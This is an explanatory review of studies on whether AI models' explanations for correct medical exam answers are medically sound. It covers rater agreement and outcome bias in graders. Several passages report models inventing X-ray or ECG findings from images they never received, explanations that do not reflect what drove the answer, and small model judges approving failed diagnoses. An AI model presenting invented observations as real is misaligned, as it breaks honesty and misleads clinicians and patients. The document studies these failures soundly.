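| Sticking with the wrong diagnosis | The model commits itself early and keeps its answer despite what it goes on to explain | No, by definition |
| Incorrect or vague conclusion | The facts are correct, but the model hedges or relies on only a few symptoms | Yes, if the conclusion is only vague |
| Ignoring missing information | The model answers although something essential, such as a scan, is missing | Yes |
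| Non-medical factual error | The model makes a mistake in arithmetic or terminology | Yes |
| Unsupported medical claim | Textbooks or other sources do not support a medical statement | Yes |
| Incorrect understanding of the task | The model chooses several options or none, or fails to explain why the others are wrong | Yes, if it only omits explanations |
| Hallucination of information | The model invents a finding that is not in the question | Yes |

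Reasoning errors were the most common. Among these, the annotators most often chose "sticking with the wrong diagnosis", followed by "incorrect or vague conclusion".

One example of the latter involves a man with a kidney stone and signs of gout. GPT-4 noted that gout is associated with uric acid stones, that these stones may not show up on an X-ray (his X-ray was clear), and that patients who have them often have acidic urine. It then rejected acidic urine, the right answer, saying that a uric acid stone was less likely. The explanation contains almost everything needed for the right answer, and a grader who checked only the individual facts would find little to correct.

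The annotators could also mark an explanation as a "reasonable response", meaning that they found no incorrect facts or flawed reasoning in it. They did this for a substantial portion of the responses, even though they could see the right answer and knew that GPT-4 had missed it. A reader without the answer would presumably find such explanations even more convincing. Some of the exam questions may also have more than one defensible answer.

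The paper calls its 44 annotators medical experts, but they were recruited through a crowdsourcing site and could have a degree in biomedical science or health rather than medicine. Ten were students working towards another degree. Three people annotated each response, with about five minutes for each.

These results can't be generalized to right answers. "Sticking with the wrong diagnosis" is common among wrong answers partly because it leads to them. A false remark about inheritance or a drug's side effects may leave the chosen option correct, so a sample of wrong answers would not include that response. The small InstructGPT study is consistent with this. Incorrect reasoning steps were more common than faults of knowledge among its wrong answers, but less common among its right answers.

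### Models released in 2025

The same gap affects the evidence on newer models. The four models that Liu and colleagues tested on the Japanese national exam in August 2025, all of which scored above 95%, were GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A licensed physician and a medical student then reviewed the explanations and reasoning traces for the wrong answers. They found three common patterns:

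- The model selected more than one option when the question allowed only one.
- It misread an X-ray or CT scan, mainly by confusing left and right.
- It put actions in the wrong order of priority in complicated clinical cases.

The four models together gave 117 wrong answers and 3,055 right ones. The reviewers read only the wrong answers that came with an explanation. The study therefore helps to explain why these models still make mistakes, but it provides no evidence on whether the reasoning behind their right answers is medically sound.

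Only the third pattern clearly concerns medical reasoning in text. The first is partly a failure to follow the exam's format, and the second involves images.

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, came closer to examining the reasoning behind correct answers. They gave 100 MedQA questions to DeepSeek R1, which shows its full chain of thought and answered 93 correctly. A clinician among the authors reviewed the reasoning, and the paper describes the seven errors one by one. It says that the reasoning in the successful cases was sound, but gives no rating scale or count of flaws. The reasoning for the four correct answers it presents in detail has only minor weaknesses, such as time spent on an antibiotic that the model did not choose.

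The paper contradicts itself on three of the seven errors, which gives some reason to doubt how closely the reasoning was checked. In one case, the clinician credits the model with recognizing that niacin, a cholesterol drug, caused a woman's flushing, but according to a separate error analysis in the same paper, the model attributed it to rare tumours. In a biochemistry question, the clinician faults the model for saying that the enzyme hexokinase has a high maximum speed, but the error analysis lists a high maximum speed as a feature of that enzyme.

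The third contradiction concerns a vomiting newborn. The paper says that the model fixated on the wrong diagnosis, duodenal atresia, but also that its chain of thought reached the correct option, A, before the model answered B. If the second account is right, this is a rare example of correct reasoning followed by a wrong letter.

Moëll and colleagues also found that the reasoning chains behind wrong answers were longer, averaging 8,118 characters against 3,648 for right answers. They suggest treating a long chain as a warning. The finding is tentative because there were only seven wrong answers, and it does not help find flawed reasoning behind right answers.

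In May 2025 the team gave ChatGPT-4o the seven questions that DeepSeek R1 had missed, and it answered six correctly. A physician checked whether each chain of thought summarized the clinical problem, listed possible diagnoses grounded in physiology, and followed the logic of treatment guidelines. The chains of thought for all six correct answers met these criteria. But six answers is a very small sample, and a chain of thought could meet all three criteria and still contain a false statement.

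None of these studies includes a physician's count of the flaws in explanations for correct answers from a model released in 2025 or 2026. The Japanese study had thousands of explanations suitable for such a count from the leading models of August 2025, but newer models have since replaced those too.

### The share of correct answers judged flawed

Chen and colleagues' study of ophthalmology questions covers specialist training rather than licensing. By the calculation above, at least roughly three in ten ratings of ChatGPT-4's correct answers recorded incorrect reasoning. Some of the mistakes could affect treatment. In one case, a model chose the right option but wrote that surgeons should discard a free cap, a flap of cornea that comes off completely during laser eye surgery.

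The table includes only studies in which someone read the explanations for correct answers and judged their medical content. All percentages are shares of correct answers, not of all answers.

| Study | Model | Right answers read | Share judged flawed | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | InstructGPT, 2022 | 16 | 12% for reasoning, 25% for knowledge, 6% for comprehension; 25% to 44% for any of these | At least one instance |
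| Savage and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | About 78 (estimate) | 18% | A false or illogical statement, detected without seeing the question |
| Ch’en and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 75 | 17% to 24% (calculated) | Any rating below "very accurate" |
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, 2024 | About 41 (estimate) | At least 30% of ratings (rough estimate) | Any incorrect reasoning |
| Moëll and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, 2025 | 93, by the paper's account | No count; "sound" overall | No stated criterion |

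The shares in the first four rows range from 6% to 44%, depending on the criterion. The questions, the readers and the definition of a flaw changed along with the model, so the shares do not show a trend over time. The similar GPT-4 figures of 18% and 17% to 24% are not directly comparable, because the first covers only errors that a reader could detect without the question, while the second includes explanations that may have been only imprecise. On questions with images, physicians found flaws in the explanations for 35.5% of the correct answers from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

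The studies are harder to compare because they treated omissions differently, so the same incomplete explanation could count as flawed in one and pass in another. Chen and colleagues scored missing content separately from incorrect reasoning, defining it as a right choice whose explanation left out something an ophthalmologist should have mentioned. In their example, the model correctly recommended that a patient with macular degeneration use a printed grid to check their vision at home, but did not mention the nutritional supplements the patient should also have been taking. Raters recorded missing content in 42.7% of their ratings of ChatGPT-4. If the raters kept to the definition, all of those ratings concerned right answers, and about half of the ratings of right answers noted an omission. The InstructGPT study grouped "insufficient" knowledge with incorrect knowledge as a fault, while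 Savage and colleagues' physicians looked for false or illogical statements.

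## Flawed explanations behind correct answers to image questions

Some licensing questions include an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). The explanation must then describe the image correctly and be medically sound. Physicians who graded GPT-4V's explanations found that the image description was the part most often wrong, even when the model chose the right option.

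### GPT-4V on the NEJM Image Challenge

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) runs an online quiz for medical professionals called the Image Challenge. It isn't a licensing exam, but it uses the same format, with an image, a question and five options. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V on 207 of its questions. (This is Qiao Jin, not the Jin who led the MedQA paper.)

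The prompt required GPT-4V to write three sections in order: a description of the image, a recall of medical knowledge that the question did not mention, and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. This let graders see which part of an explanation was wrong.

Nine physicians, each from a different field, answered the questions in their own field. They then read the NEJM's answer and explanation and marked each section of GPT-4V's responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Only one physician graded each response in the main analysis.

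GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions, which was not statistically significantly different from the 77.8% that physicians scored without reference material. With reference material, the physicians scored 95.2%. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Section with a flaw | Correct answers affected | Share of the 169 correct answers |
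|---|---|---|
| Image description | 46 | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 12.4% |
| Any of the three | 60 | 35.5% |

The first three rows add up to 82, so some of the 60 answers had flaws in more than one section. Fourteen had no flaw in the image description.

### Right answers with sound explanations

The 35.5% in the abstract is a share of the questions GPT-4V answered correctly, though it could be misread as a share of all the questions. GPT-4V answered 169 of the 207 questions correctly, and 60 out of 169 is 35.5%. No whole number out of 207 rounds to that figure.

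The physicians found no flaw in 109 correct answers, or about 53% of all the questions. The model gave a correct answer with a flawed explanation on 60 questions (29%) and a wrong answer on 38 (18%). With a sample of this size, the 35.5% rate of flawed explanations among correct answers is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 43%.

It is less clear how serious the flaws were. Jin and colleagues don't state whether they counted a "partially correct" section as flawed. They probably did, because their grading guide describes "incorrect" reasoning as leading to a wrong conclusion, which cannot apply to a right answer, yet 21 right answers had flawed reasoning. The guide also allowed a "partially correct" mark for an image description that missed only minor details, so some of the 60 explanations may have had only small gaps. The prompt's instruction to be concise may have encouraged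 these gaps.

On the other hand, the physicians may have missed some flaws. Those who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws behind GPT-4V's correct answers. But there were only nine physicians, and each graded different questions, so this is weak evidence that a higher-scoring panel would have found more flaws.

The team also did not grade the physicians' reasons for their answers, so it's unknown how often a physician who picks the right option misdescribes the image.

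In an earlier conference poster, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin reported flawed explanations for a lower share of correct answers, 27.3%, with an accuracy of 88.0%. These percentages fit the first 100 questions, which the team put to GPT-4V in October 2023, if 88 answers were correct and 24 of those had flawed explanations. The other 107 questions, from March 2024, would then account for 81 correct answers, 36 of them (44%) with flawed explanations. The 35.5% may therefore be an average of two rather different rates. Different questions, different graders or changes to the model could explain the gap.

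Most of the flaws were specific to images. Between 21 and 36 of the 169 correct answers (12% to 21%) had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how many had both kinds. This is close to the rough figures for GPT-4 on text questions, although those studies defined a flaw differently.

### How a wrong description can accompany a right answer

In one published case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, a severe form of syphilis with skin ulcers, and cited several pieces of evidence. But it did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. The mistake did not affect its answer, because the remaining evidence was enough, but it could mislead a doctor into looking for a second disease.

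In another case, GPT-4V chose the right option but gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, in which the pupils react poorly to light but narrow when the patient looks at something close. The correct diagnosis shares this sign but has a very different cause.

A model can also find the answer in the written case. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* tested the same model on exam questions that came with images. The clinical questions included the patient's history, and GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 correctly from the text alone. Adding the images did not improve its score. If the history points to one disease, the model can misread the scan and still choose correctly.

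Even when a question has almost no text, its options can reveal the answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the image from an Image Challenge question that asked only "What is the diagnosis?" The options were carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, all still chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis. GPT-4o returned a message that no image was visible, with a request for a description.

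Gu and colleagues then used 175 Image Challenge questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20%, so its earlier above-chance score had depended on the original options. The questions may have been in its training data, since the quiz is public, or it may have learned which diseases tend to be the answer when listed with certain others, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

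GPT-4V could have used the same shortcuts in Jin's study, but a wrong description does not prove that it ignored the image. The image was still in the input when the model wrote its answer, so it may have responded to a feature that it had described badly or left out.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers on licensing-style questions

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), used questions closer to a licensing exam and judged the explanations for right and wrong answers separately. In October 2023, they tested GPT-4V on 150 questions with images from AMBOSS, a question bank that medical students use to prepare for the USMLE. GPT-4V answered 95 correctly and 55 incorrectly.

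An experienced internist, a nurse and a third-year medical student compared GPT-4V's explanation for each question with one written by AMBOSS's experts, without knowing which was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. They also recorded what GPT-4V's explanation covered.

| | Right answers (95) | Wrong answers (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's explanation preferred | 19 (20%) | 47 (85%) |
| GPT-4V's explanation preferred | 15 (16%) | 0 |
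| Tie | 61 (64%) | 8 (15%) |
| GPT-4V interpreted the image | 80 (84%) | 51 (93%) |
| GPT-4V used information from the question text | 92 (97%) | 49 (89%) |
| GPT-4V's explanation was comprehensive | 75 (79%) | 4 (7%) |

The raters considered GPT-4V's explanation at least as good as the expert's for 76 of the 95 right answers. As with Med-PaLM 2, an explanation can do well in a comparison despite containing an error, so this result may not be as much better than Jin's as it looks.

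GPT-4V interpreted the image slightly more often when its answer was wrong. The raters checked whether the explanation interpreted the image in a way that supported the chosen option, so a misreading could count.

Yang and colleagues looked for specific errors only in the explanations for the 55 wrong answers. Of these, 42 showed a misunderstanding of the image, 25 had a reasoning error and 10 contained invented information. The study therefore gives no rate of flawed explanations behind right answers to compare with the 35.5%. The closest figure is the 20 right answers (21%) whose explanations were not comprehensive, but those may have been incomplete without being false.

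One example suggests that GPT-4V used an image it described. The patient had a cough, and the model diagnosed a pulmonary infarction, in which part of the lung dies for lack of blood. It cited Hampton hump, an X-ray sign of this condition. When the researchers removed the X-ray, GPT-4V switched to bacterial pneumonia, though its answer still listed an infarction as possible. The X-ray evidently affected the answer, but the test does not show that Hampton hump was the reason.

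### Findings from images that the models did not have

When the image is removed, some models answer as though it were still there and describe invented findings, which is a more serious fault than misreading an image.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 60 Italian medical exam questions that they judged impossible to answer without the image. They gave each model every question first with the real image and then with a blank one. With the blank image, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 81.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o's accuracy fell further, from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer.

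In two clear examples, GPT-5-mini answered correctly but invented findings. One question showed a chest X-ray with round shadows, which were ECG electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image instead, the model still chose "electrodes" and described the shadows as evenly spaced and outside the lungs. In the other example, it correctly chose a pacemaker for a patient with complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart do not reach the lower ones. It cited details of an ECG it had not seen, including a slow heartbeat and a faster rate in the upper chambers.

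These details are typical of the conditions, so they may well have matched the real images. Even a physician who checked the explanation against the real image might not notice the fault unless they knew that the model had received a blank image.

Models can also base invented findings on the answer options. In a question about a heart attack, the correct option mentioned ST elevation (a change on the ECG) in the chest leads. Several models given a blank image described ECG findings that matched one or another of the options.

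Felizzi and colleagues credit GPT-4o with diagnosing seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, from the text alone, without the photographs. But GPT-4o cited small pore-like openings and cysts on the surface, and the researchers' list of details from the text includes neither. This appears to be another correct answer supported by invented findings.

In a larger test, models often described images they had not been given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, some medical and some not, and supplied no images. One asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers counted a response as a "mirage" if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like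 those evaluators commonly use, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. Studies that ask a model to answer exam questions in a set format may therefore make invented descriptions more likely.

Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images. The model often answered "normal", but it more often invented a disease. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

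The same team trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It outscored radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average on questions held out from training, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

All of these tests show what models do without an image, but in an exam they would usually have one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when a model does have the image, it is impossible to tell from the response alone whether the model used it.

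Gu and colleagues tested this by swapping images instead of removing them. For 40 Image Challenge questions, they substituted an image of a disease named in one of the wrong options, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the images would have repeated its original answers and scored no more than about 17%. GPT-5 therefore responded to the new image in many cases, though not reliably.

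Training can reduce invented descriptions. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced how often 10 base models answered from a blank or wrong image, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer invented findings from blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved the wrong scan of the right general type. The trained models also refused to answer some questions that came with a valid image.

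### Whether chest X-ray explanations reflect the decision

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, tested faithfulness more directly. They asked six models questions about chest X-rays and made controlled changes to the text and images, including adding cues. They then scored each chain of thought on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether it credits what influenced the answer), and how well justified its expressed confidence was.

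Some open-source models answered as accurately as the proprietary ones, but their explanations accounted for their answers much less faithfully. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%. The gap in clinical fidelity was smaller, with proprietary models at 36.1% and open-source models at 31.7%. The researchers used their own scales, so an attribution score of 25.0% doesn't mean that 75% of the proprietary models' explanations were unfaithful.

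Moll and colleagues found that changing the text altered the explanations more than changing the images did, even though the questions were about X-rays. They also found that a model could mention an added cue without basing its explanation on the evidence. An explanation may therefore acknowledge a cue that influenced the answer and still describe the X-ray wrongly.

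## How far physicians' ratings can be relied on

The shares of flawed explanations given so far depend on the judgement of very few people. Liévin and colleagues had one medical expert read all 50 chains of thought. In Jin and colleagues' main analysis of GPT-4V, one physician graded each response, and in Ch'en and colleagues' study, each course director rated the explanations for their own questions. The first Med-PaLM study also used one clinician per answer. When only one person rates a rationale, we can't tell how much of the rating reflects the rationale and how much reflects the rater. Savage and colleagues improved on this by using two physicians, and Chen and colleagues by using three ophthalmologists.

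### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of rationales that two physicians label the same way. This share can be high even when they disagree about most of the errors. Suppose each physician flags 10 of 100 rationales as flawed, but they flag only five of the same ones. They agree on 90% of the rationales, because neither flags the other 85. But they disagree about 10 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

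Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

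Kappa has several versions, and the choice matters when errors are rare. For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues measured agreement on 140 answers, each rated by three physicians. They used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would choose every option equally often. On a yes-or-no question this fixes chance agreement at 0.5, and the example above would score 0.80 instead of 0.44. Kappa was above 0.8 on ten of the twelve rating questions and above 0.6 on the other two, which concerned missing and unnecessary content.

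Singhal and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because some faults, such as incorrect comprehension, seldom appeared. Their concern is reasonable, and *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also notes that the chance term in Cohen's kappa is unstable when one label dominates. But in that situation Randolph's kappa can be high even if raters agree only by chance. The physicians recorded incorrect reasoning in 3.8% of their ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers. If each of them had flagged 3.8% of the answers at random, any two would still have agreed on about 93% of them, and Randolph's kappa would have been about 0.85. A score above 0.8 therefore shows that the physicians agreed most answers had no reasoning error, but not that they agreed on which answers had one.

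Physicians differ even over whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged models' answers to questions without answer options. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Percent agreement and kappa differed most for two small models that were usually wrong. The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

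The task in *MedPRMBench* (2026) is closer to judging rationales. Pairs of physicians independently marked the wrong steps in 1,000 pieces of reasoning about diagnostic cases, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.69. However, both physicians in a pair saw the same error labels proposed by software, and the labels they accepted counted toward the kappa. Physicians working without those labels would probably agree less.

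For scores on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. Two experts who scored models' answers to 100 laboratory-medicine cases in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* had an ICC of 0.89. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) report an ICC of 0.80 in *CLExEval* for ratings of reasoning about rare diseases. Afolabi and colleagues report an ICC of only 0.49 for five physicians who rated answers to patients' questions.

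The ICC of 0.49 is for the average of five physicians' scores, which is more reliable than any one physician's. The standard conversion gives a single-rater ICC of 0.49 / (5 − 4 × 0.49), or about 0.16. This may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since the ICC falls when there is little real difference to detect. Even so, a value this low casts doubt on studies that rely on a single reader.

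| Study | What the raters judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, Med-PaLM 2 | Answers to the public's health questions | 3 | Randolph's kappa above 0.8 on ten questions, above 0.6 on two |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether answers were correct | 10 | Cohen's kappa 0.61 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Wrong steps in diagnostic reasoning | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |
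| *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* | Answers to laboratory-medicine cases | 2 | ICC 0.89; Cohen's kappa 0.78 for unsafe advice |
| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Reasoning about rare diseases | 2 | ICC 0.80 |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Answers to patients' questions | 5 | ICC 0.49 for the average score |

None of these figures comes from rationales for correct answers to licensing-style questions. Two physicians can also agree and both be wrong if they share a misconception.

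### How much two in sixteen can show

Hother found an incorrect reasoning step in two of InstructGPT's 16 chains of thought behind right answers, or 12.5%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count like this. For a share *p* of *n* items, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.125 and *n* = 16:

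- *p* + *z*²/2*n* = 0.125 + 0.120 = 0.245
- *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) = 1.96 × √(0.00684 + 0.00375) = 0.202
- 1 + *z*²/*n* = 1.240

The lower limit is (0.245 − 0.202) / 1.240, or 3.5%, and the upper limit is (0.245 + 0.202) / 1.240, or 36%. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits. The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a lower limit of −4%, which is impossible.

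Physicians in Jin and colleagues' study found flawed step-by-step reasoning in 21 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers. That is 12.4%, almost the same share, but the larger sample narrows the interval considerably, to 8–18%.

Having several people rate each explanation does not enlarge the sample of explanations. In Chen and colleagues' study, 42.7% of 150 ratings judged the reasoning incorrect, but the ratings came from three ophthalmologists reading the same 50 explanations. The interval around that figure is 35% to 51% if the ratings are treated as 150 separate explanations, and 30% to 56% if they are treated as 50. The right width lies between the two and depends on how closely the three ophthalmologists agreed.

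The interval also assumes that every label is right, so it leaves out any uncertainty about Hother's own judgement.

### Graders who know the right answer

Most graders know the right answer when they read a rationale. If the model chose correctly, they may overlook a gap in the reasoning because they can fill it in themselves. If the model chose wrongly, they know to look for an error and may blame a step that would otherwise have seemed reasonable.

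Physicians show outcome bias when they judge one another, meaning that they judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, with 62 physicians who supervise trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands. The supervisors read six invented cases, each with two possible endings, and scored the trainee's performance. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee's reasoning is the same in both versions, but the patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot.

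Cases that ended well scored an average of 6.26 out of 10, and cases that ended badly scored 5.25. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the ending determined whether the average was a pass or a fail. The version in which the patient recovers closely resembles a correct answer with flawed reasoning, because the diagnosis is right but the trainee never checked the alternative.

About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process rather than the result, so the supervisors seem to have thought they were assessing the reasoning. Writing the comments didn't help either, since their scores were no different when they graded the trainee again. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

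Caplan, Posner and Cheney reported this effect in 1991. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, they gave 112 anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured, and changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe.

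Neither experiment separates leniency after a good outcome from harshness after a bad one. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. They randomly assigned case endings to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and gave some of them no outcome. The table gives the percentage who considered the care adequate.

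| Case, with the quality of care it was written to show | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44 | 84 | 88 |
| Trauma (below average) | 9 | 31 | 43 |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5 | 8 | 24 |

In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference.

Physicians judged the abdominal pain and trauma cases much more harshly when the outcome was bad. A good outcome hardly changed their view of good care, but it raised the share who accepted poor care from 8% to 24%. The intervals overlap slightly, so the increase is not certain. If graders of rationales behave the same way, seeing the answer key would make them more likely to miss flaws, especially in the worst rationales behind correct answers.

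It isn't clear who is most prone to the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, cites a suggestion that seniority weakens it, but Plaum and colleagues found that years of experience made no difference.

The effect may be weaker for exam questions, where a wrong answer harms no patient. A wrong answer is also evidence of faulty reasoning, so some suspicion is justified. *Are ChatGPT’s knowledge and interpretation ability comparable to those of medical students* reports that, on a 79-question parasitology exam, whether ChatGPT's explanations were acceptable depended strongly on whether its answers were correct. This could mean that the explanations for wrong answers were worse, or that they looked worse to raters who knew the answers were wrong.

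Two of the studies already described did not tell graders whether the model was right. Savage and colleagues' physicians saw neither the question nor the reference answer. Yang and colleagues' raters could often have worked out whether GPT-4V was right from the expert's explanation shown beside its own. Neither study had graders rate the same rationales with and without the reference answer, so the size of its effect on ratings of rationales is unknown.

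Hiding the answer key can also make ratings less reliable, because a physician who doesn't know the answer may miss an error that the official explanation would have revealed. Graders could avoid having to choose by rating each rationale twice, first without the key and then with it.

### Rare diseases and fluent explanations

Ajmal M. and colleagues studied how sound models' explanations remain when there is little evidence for a diagnosis. They used 40 published diagnostic cases of rare disease rather than exam questions, and the models had to name the disease without answer options. Clinicians prepared five versions of each case. The first was the complete account, the second left out the name of the disease, and the other three removed more and more of the important clues.

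Two small models wrote out their reasoning and then a final diagnosis. They were GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained for medicine. The team also tried GPT-5.1-chat but dropped it because it refused to write out step-by-step reasoning.

The study's 5,600 "expert-physician annotations" are individual scores. Two models each answered 200 versions, and two raters scored each of the 400 outputs on seven scales (400 × 7 × 2 = 5,600). The panel consisted of two licensed physicians and two senior interns with four and a half years of medical education. Building the dataset and scoring the outputs took about 1,000 hours, which helps explain why such studies are small.

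GPT-4o-mini named the right disease in 95.0% of the complete accounts and 32.5% of the versions with the fewest clues. The complete accounts could include the name of the disease, which makes the 95.0% less impressive. In the versions with the fewest clues, the raters gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 0.45 out of 1 for the diagnosis but 0.88 for clear communication. Its score for the depth of its justification never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT's justifications got visibly worse when it failed to identify the disease.

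The human ratings collected by Ajmal M. and colleagues show that clear writing is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. They do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that fluent explanations remain persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong. The raters marked the wrong diagnoses down, so the writing did not fool them on that point, and the researchers did not ask other readers whether they believed the explanations.

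The study also reports a 68.6% "reasoning-to-output mismatch", in which the correct disease appears in the model's thinking but not in its final answer. That percentage is of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong diagnoses, so the mismatch occurred in 59 cases, or about 30% of the model's 200 outputs. HuatuoGPT had the same mismatch in 44 of its 100 wrong diagnoses.

"Mismatch" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. A program checked whether the correct disease appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning, and the researchers had prompted the models to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones. A model that listed the right disease and then ruled it out for a bad reason would count as a mismatch, even though its final answer followed from its reasoning.

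In one case, a newborn had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT wrote that both this and duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, seemed plausible. It then chose duodenal atresia and wrote that surgery had confirmed it. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong diagnosis and the same claim about surgery.

The human raters gave HuatuoGPT's diagnosis a score of 0, but automated judges gave it full marks. To see how common such disagreements were, the researchers collected 142 outputs that the human raters had scored 0.25 or lower and asked four language models to score them. Each model judge had the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

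| Model judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the failures on diagnosis but 97.0% of the failures on weighing alternative diagnoses. The correct diagnosis evidently helped it check the answer but hardly helped it check the reasoning.

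All four judges are small models, and much stronger ones are now available. The test set also contained only failures. Without good outputs for comparison, the test can't distinguish a judge that approved everything from one that was too generous, because the two could get similar scores.

### Physicians and laypeople reading the same answers

Patients read these explanations too, and they can't check whether they are medically correct. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks for medical advice. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a short answer to every question. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The two groups used different scales, some of which appear below.

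| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

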